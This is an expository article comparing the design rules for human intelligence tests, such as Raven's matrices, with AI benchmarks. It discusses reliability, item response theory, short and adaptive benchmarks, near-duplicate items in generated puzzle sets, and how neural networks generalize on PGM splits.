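# Design requirements for intelligence tests, and why AI benchmarks have trouble meeting them

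## Four requirements for an intelligence test, and the basic terms

An intelligence test is a set of problems that psychologists use to estimate a mental ability they cannot observe directly. Over about a century, they have settled on rules for how many problems to include, what to show in them, and how hard to make each one. AI researchers also score their systems on sets of problems, called benchmarks, and some benchmarks closely copy the format of intelligence tests without following the same rules. These benchmarks often use matrix reasoning items, which are grids of figures with one missing. The test-taker completes the grid by finding the rules that govern its rows and columns.

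An intelligence test item might show a grid of three rows and three columns. The top row holds a black circle, a striped square and a white triangle. The middle row holds a white square, a black triangle and a striped circle. The bottom row holds a striped triangle, a white circle and an empty cell. Only one of the eight candidate figures under the grid fits the empty cell.

The top row has one circle, one square and one triangle, and the middle row has the same three shapes in a different order, so each shape seems to appear once per row. The bottom row has a triangle and a circle, so it lacks a square. Each complete row also has one black, one striped and one white figure, and the bottom row lacks a black one. The answer is therefore a black square. The third column is consistent with this answer, since it has a white triangle and a striped circle and also lacks both a square and a black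 figure. A careful item writer would include a white square and a black circle among the eight candidates, to catch anyone who had found only one of the two rules.

*Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Yang and Kunda, 2023) reviews how people and machines solve matrix items. It includes a series of new items that imitate the best-known matrix test without revealing its contents. An item with one rule for shape and another for texture is among the hardest in the series.

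The test they were imitating goes back to the 1930s, when John C. Raven was working with Lionel Penrose, a geneticist and psychiatrist, on the hereditary and environmental causes of intellectual disability. The researchers had to test large numbers of parents and children at home, at school or at work. Full-length intelligence tests took hours, some of the subjects could not read, and many workplaces were too noisy for spoken questions. Raven therefore wanted a short test that used no words and was as self-explanatory as possible. He also drew on the theory of his teacher Charles Spearman, who had noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and had attributed this to a single underlying factor, *g*, or general intelligence. Raven designed his matrices to measure one component of *g*, the ability to make sense of something confusing, and wrote a separate vocabulary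 test for the other, the ability to absorb and recall what one has learned.

On the practice items, the administrator tells the test-taker which answer is right but never why, because Raven wanted to measure the ability to work out why.

### The basic terms

Each scored problem in a test or benchmark is an *item*, and the material it presents (here, the shapes and their fillings) is its *stimulus*. The ability behind the answers is the *construct*. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to apply psychological measurement to language models, describes constructs as abstract attributes that help to explain and predict behaviour. Testers cannot observe a construct directly, so they infer it from the answers. Two terms describe how good that inference is.

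*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between test-takers and not chance. It runs from 0 to 1. Classical test theory, one of the three frameworks in which Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, treat the subject, starts from the assumption that every observed score is a true score plus some random error. Then:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

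If a group's scores have a variance of 100 and true differences account for 80 of it, reliability is 0.80. The remaining 20 is error, which gives a standard error of about 4.5 points (the square root of 20) around any one person's true score. True scores, like constructs, can't be observed, so testers estimate reliability indirectly, for instance by correlating people's scores on two equivalent versions of a test.

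*Validity* is how far the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. A test can be reliable without being valid. If the stripes in the example were printed so finely that only people with sharp eyes could tell them from plain grey, the same people would fail each time, so the scores would be consistent, but they would partly measure eyesight. The fine stripes would be a *confound*, a feature of an item that affects scores but isn't part of the construct. Validity is a property of how scores are interpreted, not of the test itself. For example, the British military used Raven's matrices to sort recruits in the Second World War. The claim that a score predicts who will be a good soldier needs different evidence from the claim that it reflects *g*.

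*Difficulty* and *discrimination* describe single items. They get an exact meaning from item response theory (IRT), a family of models that give the probability of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. The simplest, the one-parameter model, is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both measured on the same scale. Zero is commonly defined as the average ability of a reference group, and one unit as one standard deviation. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so an item's difficulty is the ability level at which a test-taker has an even chance of solving it. For example, if the black-square item has a difficulty of 0.5 and a person has an ability of 1.5, the exponent is −1 and the person's chance of solving the item is 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37, or about 73%.

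The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, which multiplies the gap:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 2, a person one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and a person one unit below succeeds 12% of the time. With a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. The first item separates the two people well and the second hardly does, although the items are equally difficult.

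Neither formula accounts for guessing, though a person who guesses at random on an eight-choice item has a one-in-eight chance of being right. A three-parameter model adds a minimum probability of a correct answer for this reason. All these models need data from many test-takers before the estimates of a and b become stable. Ye and colleagues point out that a benchmark can produce an accuracy figure from a single AI system. That figure alone does not show which items are hard for systems in general, or which items separate strong systems from weak ones.

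### The four requirements

Yang and Kunda set out what designers expect of a human intelligence test in one long sentence, which contains four requirements.

The test should be short, because a tired person would do worse on the later questions for reasons unrelated to ability. Raven also had to test whole families at a time.

An intelligence test's stimuli should be varied, and usually none should repeat within a test. Yang and Kunda give no reason, but the obvious one is that a person who has solved the black-square item can reuse the answer if the item reappears with a pentagon in place of the circle, so the second item adds little new information about ability. This requirement should not be read too strictly, because Raven deliberately used similar kinds of figures and relations across his items. Items can share a format as long as they don't repeat the same problem.

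The stimuli should also be concise, so that they introduce no confounds. Whether something is a confound depends on the construct being measured. Yang and Kunda note that Raven's original matrices require little perceptual work and are difficult mostly because people must find abstract relations, whereas some later tests use matrix items that require people to mentally rotate complicated solid objects. Mental rotation would be a confound in Raven's test, but it is part of what a test covering spatial ability is meant to measure.

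Finally, the items should be spread evenly from easy to hard, so that the test can measure people at different levels of ability. In the one-parameter model, a person has a 95% chance of correctly answering an item three units below their ability, so the tester learns almost nothing from a correct answer. Raven arranged his items in order of difficulty for a related reason, to make something like a ruler.

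These requirements can conflict. Several broad intelligence tests include a matrix section, which has to be short to keep the whole test to a reasonable length. Yang and Kunda observe that these sections do not always keep Raven's gradual progression from easy to hard items. A designer with fifteen items cannot cover as many levels of difficulty as one with sixty.

The list is one review's brief summary and ends in "and so on". Yang and Kunda say that their account of what makes human tests valid is incomplete. The closest thing to an official text is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) have published jointly since 1966. On its *Testing Standards* page, NCME describes it as the gold standard for guidance on testing in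 the United States and beyond.

The 2014 edition of the Standards requires a test developer to state what the scores are supposed to mean and what they will be used for, and then to produce evidence for that interpretation. It has no rule that a test must be short or that a stimulus must never repeat. The developer decides the length and records it. In *The Test Development Process*, a set of course slides, the test specification includes length along with purpose, content and format, and the developer then tries the items out, revises them and tries them again.

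Yang and Kunda's requirements still overlap a good deal with the Standards. The Standards treat what Yang and Kunda call confounding factors as "construct-irrelevant" influences on a score. Yang and Kunda's call for varied stimuli roughly matches the Standards' warning against "construct underrepresentation", where a test covers too little of the ability, as a reading test with only one kind of passage would. The Standards also recognise that a test may measure precisely at one score level and poorly at another, which an even spread of difficulty is meant to prevent.

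One can check most of the four requirements by inspecting the items and some response data, while meeting the Standards requires an argument about what the scores mean. A benchmark could satisfy all four requirements and still fall short of the Standards because nobody had said what its score measures. A very long benchmark could also be justifiable, since software does not get tired.

### Generated benchmarks and the two claims

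Psychologists write most intelligence-test items by hand, and Yang and Kunda cite an attrition rate of up to 50% between drafting and the final item bank. The original Raven tests contain only about a hundred items in total. That was enough for testing people, but the AI systems of the late 2010s learned from examples and needed a hundred thousand or more, which is more than any team could write.

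The solution was automatic item generation, in which items come from a written procedure instead of an author's judgement about each one. People can follow such a procedure without a computer. In 1986 Lutz Hornke and Michael Habon gave hired students a set of shapes and a list of permitted choices, and the students produced 648 matrix items by following the steps. A *generated benchmark* is one whose items a program produces in this way, usually in very large numbers.

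Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), which David Barrett and colleagues released in 2018, has about 1.2 million items, and Yang and Kunda reconstruct how its generator works. The program first selects one to four rules from a set of 29. Each rule combines a relation, a type of object and an attribute, such as "progression" applied to the size of shapes. The program then selects whether each rule runs along the rows or down the columns, and which values appear, such as three particular sizes. Attributes that no rule governs either stay constant or vary at random as a distraction. Finally, the program draws the picture. The black-square item would take two rules, one permuting shape and one permuting filling, both along the rows.

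Chi Zhang and colleagues published RAVEN, a second widely used set, in 2019. It uses seven fixed layouts for the figures inside each cell, and every item follows four rules, all applied along the rows. Developers normally train a system on one part of such a set and test it on another part from the same generator. Human test-takers, by contrast, get a few practice items, and test publishers try to keep the real test items secret.

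Language-model benchmarks more often consist of questions that people wrote or collected, but the measurement practices are similar. Ye and colleagues find that psychological test designers focus on the quality of each item and its link to a defined construct, while benchmark builders tend to use a great many items and report average accuracy. They expect the number of items to make benchmark scores reliable, but they are much less sure about validity, which they say is not a primary concern for benchmark builders.

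Yang and Kunda give their own assessment in two claims of about a sentence each. The first is that AI tests do not easily satisfy the four requirements. They do not discuss the requirements individually or estimate the consequences of violating each one. They treat this as separate from a deeper problem, which is that a machine may reach the same answers as a person by quite different means.

Their second claim is that psychologist Susan Embretson's Cognitive Design System Approach is an exception. In this approach, designers build items from a tested model of how people solve them, so they can predict an item's difficulty from its design. The method is well established in human testing. Huff, Nichols and Schneider (2025), in *Designing and Developing Educational Assessments*, list it among several approaches to "principled assessment design", in which developers state from the start what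 they mean to measure and the reasons for each design decision. But it is an odd exception to a rule about AI tests, because nobody had yet used it to build one, as Yang and Kunda add in the same sentence.

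## Test length: how few items can measure well

Any single answer is partly luck. Over many items the lucky and unlucky answers tend to cancel out, so a longer test is usually more reliable, and a designer who keeps a test short gives up some reliability. In 1910 Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula for how much. If a test has reliability r, and the designer makes it k times as long with items of the same quality, then:

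new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula follows from the definition of reliability. Suppose scores on a 60-item test have a variance of 100, of which 90 comes from true differences and 10 from error, so the reliability is 0.90. Doubling the test doubles each person's true score, which multiplies the variance of true scores by four, to 360. The errors on the two halves are independent, so their variances add up to 20. The new reliability is 360/380, or about 0.95.

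The table applies the formula to other lengths of the same test. Its last column gives the standard error around a person's true score on an IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15 points.

| Items | k | Reliability | Standard error (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 8.3 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 6.4 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.90 | 4.7 |
| 120 | 2 | 0.95 | 3.4 |
| 600 | 10 | 0.99 | 1.6 |

Cutting the test from 60 items to 15 lowers reliability by 0.21, while lengthening it from 60 to 600 raises reliability by only 0.09. The gain looks larger in IQ points, since the standard error falls by about two-thirds, but few testers would ask someone to answer ten times as many problems for it. The formula also assumes errors on different items are independent, so near-copies of existing items raise reliability less than it predicts.

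### Does a long test tire people out?

Ackerman and Kanfer (2009), in *Test length and cognitive fatigue*, tested the fatigue argument for short tests on 239 first-year university students. Each student took three versions of the SAT, an American college admission test, lasting 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 hours. The researchers balanced the order of the sessions and the test forms across students so that practice would not favour one length.

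The students felt more tired the longer they worked, as expected, but their average scores were higher in the two longer sessions than in the shortest one. Differences in the students' personality, interests and motivation predicted tiredness better than session length did.

Ian Fillmore and Devin Pope found some evidence to the contrary among American school students who took two Advanced Placement exams in the same year. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *"Cognitive Fatigue" and Task Performance* (2013), students with ten days between the exams were 8% more likely to pass both than students with one day. Fatigue could explain the difference, but the extra days also gave students more time to revise. Ackerman and Kanfer's experiment is a better test of the effect of length, because they controlled how long each student worked.

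The result may not carry over to the young children and factory workers Raven tested, who, unlike university students, were not used to long exams. For adults who are used to them, fatigue looks like a weak reason to keep a test under an hour. The better reason is that later items add little reliability but still take time.

### Why benchmarks have thousands of items

Three widely used language-model benchmarks show the difference in scale. HellaSwag has 10,042 items, in which a model must pick the most plausible continuation of a short scene from four options. GSM8K has 1,319 test items, all school-level math word problems. Winogrande, which mostly tests reading comprehension, has 1,267 items.

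AI benchmarks can be long because a language model does not tire and nobody has to sit with it while it works. Items have also been easy to get. According to *PATCH Psychometrics AssisTed benChmarking of Large Language Models* (2024), builders usually either ask a convenient group, such as crowd workers, to write questions, as they did for GSM8K, or collect questions from websites, textbooks and school exams, as they did for MMLU, a large test of academic and professional subjects. Many skip the expert review and trial runs that a test for people would go through, and some of the resulting items have missing information or wrong answer keys. Builders also seem to have relied on size for coverage, hoping that a large enough collection would include every part of an ability.

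Developers have one good reason to use long tests, which is that they often compare models with very similar ability. If a model would correctly answer 80% of all possible questions of a given kind, its score on a random sample of n questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). That is about 5 percentage points with 60 questions and 0.4 points with 10,000. To show that a model at 81% is better than one at 80%, a developer wants the difference to be about twice its standard error. This takes roughly 12,800 questions if each model gets its own sample. Giving both models the same questions helps, because the questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If exactly one of the two models is right on one question in ten, about 4,000 questions are enough.

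An intelligence tester rarely needs to separate two people that finely. A developer choosing between two versions of a model may need to, and a test of 60 randomly chosen items would be of little use for that.

### Sixty-question benchmarks

*Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (Gignac and Ilić, 2025) examined whether an AI benchmark could be as short as a human intelligence test, which typically has 15 to 60 items. Gignac and Ilić used the answers of 591 language models to HellaSwag, Winogrande and GSM8K to build a short form of about 60 items from each benchmark.

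Ilić and Gignac had also arrived at 591 models in an earlier study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results. Many were slight variations on one another, so including them all would have been like testing the same person several times. A clustering program cut the list to 2,680. Ilić and Gignac then removed 264 models that had disappeared from the site and one duplicate, which left 2,415. Finally, they treated two models as too similar if they had the same number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and names within 20 single-character edits of each other. This left 591.

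Gignac and Ilić chose the items using standard question selection procedures, according to RiotIQ's post on the paper, also titled *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks*. RiotIQ makes an intelligence test and says it uses similar procedures. Such procedures usually start by dropping items that nearly everyone gets right or nearly everyone gets wrong. The designer then correlates each remaining item with the total score and keeps those on which stronger test-takers clearly do better.

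The short forms had 58 to 60 items. Gignac and Ilić estimated their reliability using coefficient omega, which measures how consistently the items go together. Reliability was 0.96 for Winogrande and 0.99 for HellaSwag and GSM8K. Scores on the short forms correlated at about 0.90 with those on the full benchmarks. A model's parameter count also predicted performance slightly better on the short forms than on the full benchmarks. Gignac and Ilić read this as evidence that the short forms measure ability at least as well, since larger models tend to be more capable.

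Adding items to a test with a reliability of 0.99 can raise its reliability by at most 0.01, so by that measure most of HellaSwag is redundant. But reliability depends on the group tested, and the 591 models differed greatly in ability. Suppose true differences account for 99 units of variance and error for 1. If a developer tests only the best models, and their abilities spread over a fifth of the original range, the true variance falls to about 4 while the error variance stays at 1, which gives a reliability of 0.80. The same 60 items can therefore rank a varied group of models very well but be mediocre at ranking the few that a buyer is choosing between.

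The correlation of 0.90 between the short and full versions is also lower than chance error alone would produce, since two interchangeable tests that each had a reliability of 0.96 would correlate at 0.96. The two versions probably measure slightly different things, or the relation between their scores is curved. The short score accounts for about 81% of the variance in the full score, which is enough for a rough ranking but not for replacing one published score with the other.

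### Adaptive tests

A fixed short test gives every model the same items, so some are wasted on a strong model that was almost certain to solve them. Designers of human tests can avoid this with *adaptive testing*, in which a computer chooses each item based on the answers so far. *From Static Benchmarks to Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed doing the same for AI, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a large scale.

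To estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every item, they fitted a two-parameter IRT model to each of six benchmarks, including HellaSwag, GSM8K and MMLU, using the results of 102 language models. Each new language model then starts with the same item. If it answers correctly, its estimated ability rises and it gets a harder item, and if it answers wrongly, it gets an easier one. At each step the program picks the unused item that gives the most information at the current ability estimate, which means one with high discrimination and a difficulty close to that estimate. The test stops after a set number of items, and the program reports the estimated ability instead of the percentage correct.

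Hofmann and colleagues tested this on six models whose developers had published 61 to 94 saved copies of each from different stages of training. A useful test should predict performance on other tests, so they used each copy's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on a different benchmark for the same kind of ability, and measured how many places off the prediction was. They also tried random items with IRT scoring to separate the effects of the method's two parts.

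| Average error in predicted rank (Hofmann and colleagues) | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage correct | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive items, IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

Fifty adaptively selected items did slightly better than 500 random items scored the ordinary way. More than half of the improvement at 50 items came from IRT scoring, which depends on which items a model solved as well as how many. With 500 items, adaptive selection made almost no difference to the predictions.

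Adaptive selection made scores much steadier. Developers test a model repeatedly during training to see whether it is improving, and a jumpy score makes that hard to judge. With 50 random items and ordinary scoring, the score's total movement up and down over the training run was about 19 times its net change. IRT scoring alone reduced this ratio to about 16, and adaptive selection reduced it to 6.5. Earlier attempts to shorten benchmarks with IRT used fixed sets of items, and Hofmann and colleagues found that these could give less steady scores than random items. The ratio was 30.5 for a 100-item set from *tinyBenchmarks*, one such attempt, and 19.8 for 100 random items.

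Adaptive selection also avoided faulty items. Other researchers had checked MMLU for wrong answer keys and similar errors. A random set of 100 items contained 0.75 faulty items on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. A strong model is no more likely than a weak one to match a wrong answer key, so items with wrong keys tend to have low discrimination and the program rarely picks them.

The number of items can also vary. In one trial on HellaSwag, the program stopped testing when the standard error of its estimate of a model's ability fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. It used about 20 items early in the model's training and more than 80 midway through.

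A second study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), shows where the advantage ends. The researchers gave 192 chat models eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. The benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless requests that only look harmful, and is truthful. The researchers chose items using three-quarters of the models and tested the choice on the remaining quarter, repeating this with 20 random splits.

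Their analysis grouped the benchmarks into three underlying tendencies: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of requests whose harm depends on context. They built a fixed 25-item test for each, for a total of 75 items, or under 2% of the full set. Compared with random sets of the same size, these tests reduced the error in estimating the full score by 24% for refusal, 15% for truthfulness and only 3% for contextual harm.

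The researchers could estimate scores on three of the individual benchmarks with 18–34% less error using about ten adaptive items than using ten random ones. These benchmarks have between 296 and 1,318 items, so a ten-item test is 97–99% shorter. At 25 items, the advantage shrank to 4–21%. By 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

A likely explanation is that the full score averages over every item, including the poor ones. A random sample resembles the full set, and its error keeps shrinking as it grows. A selected set leaves out some kinds of item, and adding more of the kinds already chosen does not correct for that. Careful selection therefore helps most when the test has to be very short. Anyone who can run a few hundred items and only wants the benchmark's own score can draw them at random.

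### What a short test can lose

Item selection may leave out items that matter to some users. HarmBench, a safety benchmark, includes requests to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics. Ai2, an American research institute, analyzed 100 language models and found that these questions were much less related to general safety than HarmBench's other questions. A procedure that keeps the items most closely related to the total score would tend to drop them. The shorter test would have higher reliability, but a company worried about copyright would learn less from it. To limit this problem, designers of human tests set the number of items for each content area before they look at the statistics.

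Selecting items also cannot fix a poor benchmark, because sixty reliable items from it may still consistently measure the wrong thing. *What the HellaSwag?* (2025), a study of HellaSwag's validity, cites a survey of more than a hundred common-sense benchmarks that found widespread quality problems.

Short tests also tend to agree with long ones better for groups than for individuals. *Limited Internal Comparability of General Intelligence Composites* (Grieder, Bünger and colleagues, 2021) compared full IQ scores with short-version scores from the same sessions, mostly based on two subtests, for more than 5,500 people who took one of three intelligence tests. The scores agreed well for the groups as a whole, but agreement for individuals was often unsatisfactory, especially at very high and very low IQs. This weakness matters for AI developers because they are usually interested in one particular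 model, often one near the top.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues similarly found that a 40-item test could separate 99.5% of pairs of language models on at least one of the eight benchmarks. The remaining 41 pairs had nearly equal estimated abilities, but in half of them the two models had different results on at least 1,052 items across the full set. Two models with the same score on a short test can therefore behave differently on a large share of the questions.

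The most serious problem for AI is that the choice of items depends on the models used for calibration. Designers of human tests can often calibrate on thousands of people who are much like later test-takers, whereas benchmark designers have a hundred or two hundred models, and later models will be better. Even among existing models, some items look highly discriminating by luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items using one half, and measured the discrimination of those items on the other. The items kept only 38% of their discrimination on HarmBench and 28% on another benchmark, AdvBench. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 76% and 68%.

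No correction of that kind helps with a model stronger than all the calibration models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items none of their 102 models solved all received the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test would soon reach those items with a stronger model and have no basis for choosing among them. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend regularly refitting the IRT model with new results. Gignac and Ilić's short forms have a related limit, since a model that solves nearly every GSM8K problem will score close to full marks whichever 60 they chose. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) warns that shortcuts based on which items earlier models passed or failed together can also mislead when a new model specialises in one field.

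Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, call it fragile to assume that future models will fail where earlier ones did. They propose choosing items by their cognitive demands, which also lets designers shorten a new benchmark before many models have taken it. The resulting test would depend less on past models, but only if the designer has correctly identified those demands.

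## Repeated stimuli: what near-duplicate items do to a score

Like the Spearman–Brown formula, IRT models assume a form of independence between items, known as *local independence*: among test-takers of equal ability, those who solve one item are no more likely than the others to solve a second. For any two items and a person of ability θ:

P(both correct, given θ) = P(first correct, given θ) × P(second correct, given θ)

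Local independence requires responses to two items to be independent only given θ, meaning among people of equal ability. In a group of mixed ability, people who solve one matrix item usually do better on the next because they tend to be more able, and a test in which this didn't happen would be useless.

Answers to near-duplicate items are linked even among people of the same ability. Suppose a person's ability equals the difficulty of the black-square item, so the chance of solving it is one half. The chance of solving both it and an unrelated item of the same difficulty is one quarter. But if the second item is the pentagon version of the first, nearly everyone who solves the first will solve the second, and most people who miss the first will miss the second. The chance of solving both is then close to one half.

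Shared material has the same effect. In a reading test with five questions on one passage, a person who already knows the topic has an advantage on all five. Similarly, when a writer or program makes items from a template by changing only the details, a test-taker tends to get them all right or all wrong.

A language model usually answers each benchmark item in a fresh session, so unlike a person it cannot reuse an earlier solution. Its answers to near-duplicate items can still agree more than its general ability would predict, because the same gap in its training or the same lucky shortcut affects all of them. A researcher who fits a two-parameter IRT model to such items will tend to overestimate their discrimination and the test's reliability, because ability is the only source of agreement between answers in that model.

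### What repetition costs in information

Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview 20 people on each of 50 streets instead of 1,000 people from all over a city, since neighbours resemble each other. They measure the loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the within-group correlation. ρ is 0 if a system's results on items from the same template are no more alike than its results on items from different templates, and 1 if its results within each template are always the same.

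The formula comes from the variance of the total score. If each item's result has variance v, the total over m independent items has variance m × v. When the items share a template, each item's result is also correlated with the other m − 1, which adds m × (m − 1) × ρ × v to the variance. Dividing the new variance by m × v gives the design effect.

If a benchmark has 1,000 items, 20 from each of 50 templates, and items from the same template have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The benchmark is then only as informative as 1,000 / 6.7, or about 149, independent items. If a model gets 80% right, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, but the correct figure is about 3.3. If it takes 12,800 independent questions to tell a model at 81% from one at 80%, it would take about 86,000 questions of this kind.

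Adding more variants of the same templates hardly helps. At this correlation, items made from 50 templates can never carry more information than 50 / 0.3, or about 167, independent items, however many a program makes. Making ten items from each of 100 templates, 1,000 in all, would give the equivalent of 270 independent items. A builder with a fixed budget should therefore spend it on new templates.

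Human-written benchmarks can have the same weakness. MMLU's items come in 57 subject blocks, and *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) puts its effective sample size "closer to 57 than to 14,042".

The design effect assumes that the templates are a sample from a wider set of problems. A tester who cares only about those 50 templates loses no precision, because all 1,000 items help measure performance on them. A score on a matrix benchmark can therefore measure performance on the generator's own puzzles very precisely, and abstract reasoning much less precisely.

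### How two generators repeat themselves

In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) built PGM's 29 rules from a short list of components, including five relations. In a *progression*, a value such as size increases from cell to cell. In a *consistent union*, the same three values appear in each row in any order, as the circle, square and triangle do in the black-square item. The other three are logical operations, in which the third cell contains whatever appears in both of the first two cells (AND), in at least one of them (OR), or in exactly one of them (XOR).

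All five relations can apply to the size, colour or type of a shape. Three can apply to the positions of shapes and two to their number, for a total of 20 rules about shapes. There are nine more rules about lines, five for colour and four for type. The colours are ten shades of grey, and there are ten sizes, seven shapes and six kinds of line.

Two different rules can be paired in 406 ways. The generator never combines a rule about number with a rule about position, since changing one would disturb the other, which leaves 400 pairs. If it allows every other combination of up to four rules, there are about 25,800 combinations. The 1.2 million training items would then average about 46 per combination. Items that share a combination pose the same abstract problem, though they look different because the generator picks new shades, sizes and distractions each time.

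RAVEN has a smaller set of 15 rules. Each item has one rule for the number or position of its figures and one each for their type, size and colour. The figures' orientation and uniformity also vary, but only as a distraction. Yang and Kunda found from the source code that RAVEN's system for describing images could have produced many layouts, but that the developers hand-coded seven. These are a single figure in the centre, two grids, two figures side by side, two figures one above the other, and two layouts in which an outer figure contains either one figure or a small grid.

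The two benchmarks also overlap with each other. PGM's line drawings have nearly the same layout as RAVEN's single central figure, its shapes sit in almost the same grid as one of RAVEN's, and both generators use similar attributes and relations. A system that does well on both has therefore shown less than if it had passed two unrelated tests, even leaving aside a flaw in RAVEN's answer choices that let networks guess without looking at the grid. Yang and Kunda note that both generators rarely or never produce some features that a human item writer can, such as a figure whose changes depend on another figure's.

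### Training and testing on the same patterns

When a developer trains a neural network on one part of a PGM pool and tests it on another, the two parts share rules but no pictures. Barrett and colleagues call this the neutral split and say it separates training from test items only at the level of pixels.

They knew this was a weak test. People who prepare for an intelligence test can spoil it by learning tricks that work only on that test, and neural networks are even more prone to this because they can memorise so much. The researchers therefore made seven more splits, each of which keeps something out of the training items and puts it into every test item. *Slot Abstractors* (2024), a later paper on networks for such puzzles, reports that each of the eight versions has 1.2 million training items, 20,000 validation items and 200,000 test items.

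The table gives the results for the researchers' best network, which compares the cells of the grid in pairs and scores each candidate answer. Validation items are new pictures of the same kind as the training items. Random guessing would score 12.5%.

| What is new in the test items (Barrett and colleagues) | Accuracy on validation items | Accuracy on test items |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pictures (neutral split) | 63.0% | 62.6% |
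| Sizes or shades between the ones in training | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Pairs of familiar rules that never appeared together | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Pairs of familiar attributes that never appeared together | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven of the 29 rules | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Any rule about the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| Sizes or shades from the other half of the range | 69.3% | 17.2% |

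Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing test scores across rows, because the sets may differ in difficulty, but comparing scores within a row is fair. On the neutral split, accuracy was almost the same on validation and test items, as expected when both are generated the same way. With shape colour held out, accuracy fell from 59.1% on validation items to chance on test items, even though the network had practised the same relations on other attributes, including line colour. The researchers remark that a person who could apply XOR to line colour would almost certainly manage it for shape colour.

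Training the network to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle, as well as choose the answer, raised accuracy on the neutral split to 76.9% and on new pairs of rules from 41.9% to 56.3%. Accuracy barely changed on new attributes or on sizes and shades beyond the training range.

This measurement problem doesn't depend on the network's age. Nobody could have told from the neutral score alone whether the network had learned XOR in general or a separate trick for each attribute. By 2020, Jahrens and Martinetz had reached 98.0% on PGM test items by extending a network of the same general type and changing how they trained it (*Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks*). Yang and Kunda still concluded in 2023 that such networks had not learned the abstract concepts, because the networks did poorly when familiar concepts appeared in unfamiliar pictures.

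### People with and without practice

Barrett and colleagues also tested people on 18 PGM items from the neutral split. They limited the sizes and shades to four clearly different values so that nobody would fail by confusing two similar greys. People with a lot of experience of such tests could score above 80%. Yang and Kunda report that those without experience failed almost all the items, but Barrett and colleagues wrote only that unprepared people "would often fail to answer all the questions", which could mean that they got some wrong or left some blank.

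Yang and Kunda consider this the wrong result for an intelligence test. If experienced people do well on a test and newcomers fail, it looks more like a measure of what people have already learned, which Raven measured separately with his vocabulary test. PGM's rules are hard to guess for someone who doesn't know, for example, that the greys in the third column might be the XOR of those in the other two. But there are only 29 rules to learn.

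The trial is weak evidence. It was informal, and Barrett and colleagues do not say how many people took part and decline to treat the scores as a human baseline. They also did not assign some people to practise and others not to, so the experienced people may already have been better at puzzles, or keener on them.

An experiment on Raven's own test points the same way. In *The Role of Rule Knowledge in Inductive Reasoning*, Lösche (2016) studied 644 people with an average age of 12 and explained the rules to some of them before they took Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, the version for more able test-takers. Knowing the rules clearly raised their scores and strengthened their correlation with working memory, the capacity to hold and process information at the same time. Two further experiments, with 366 and 393 participants, largely confirmed both results.

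Practice can therefore change what a test measures as well as how well people do on it. Lösche first thought that telling people the rules removed the need to discover them and left mainly the need to keep track of several at once. A fourth experiment, which recorded the eye movements of 47 people, suggested another explanation. People who knew the rules tended to work out the answer in their heads and then look for it among the choices, an effective strategy that puts more load on working memory. On either explanation, two people with the same score may have shown different abilities if only one of them knew the rules.

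Raven's test also contains repetition. Yang and Kunda trace the matrices in the Advanced version to five relations from a 1990 analysis by the psychologist Patricia Carpenter and colleagues. Most of PGM's relations come from the same list. The 60-item Standard version has five sets, each with its own theme and items that progress from easy to hard. Someone who works out a relation on an early item can look for it later, so the items are probably not strictly locally independent. Armstrong and Woodley (2013) argue that people get better with retesting at tests that depend on a limited set of rules, and note that Raven's matrices are particularly sensitive to this effect.

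Some learning during a test may even be desirable if the construct includes the ability to pick up a new rule. Everyone who takes Raven's test for the first time gets the same few examples in the same order, so those who learn more from them have arguably shown more of that ability. The designer has to limit how much practice the test provides and keep later items different enough that a familiar relation doesn't give away the answer. PGM's training set has as many items as 20,000 copies of Raven's Standard version, and practice on that scale is another reason to doubt that a network's score can be compared with a person's.

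### Repeating items on purpose

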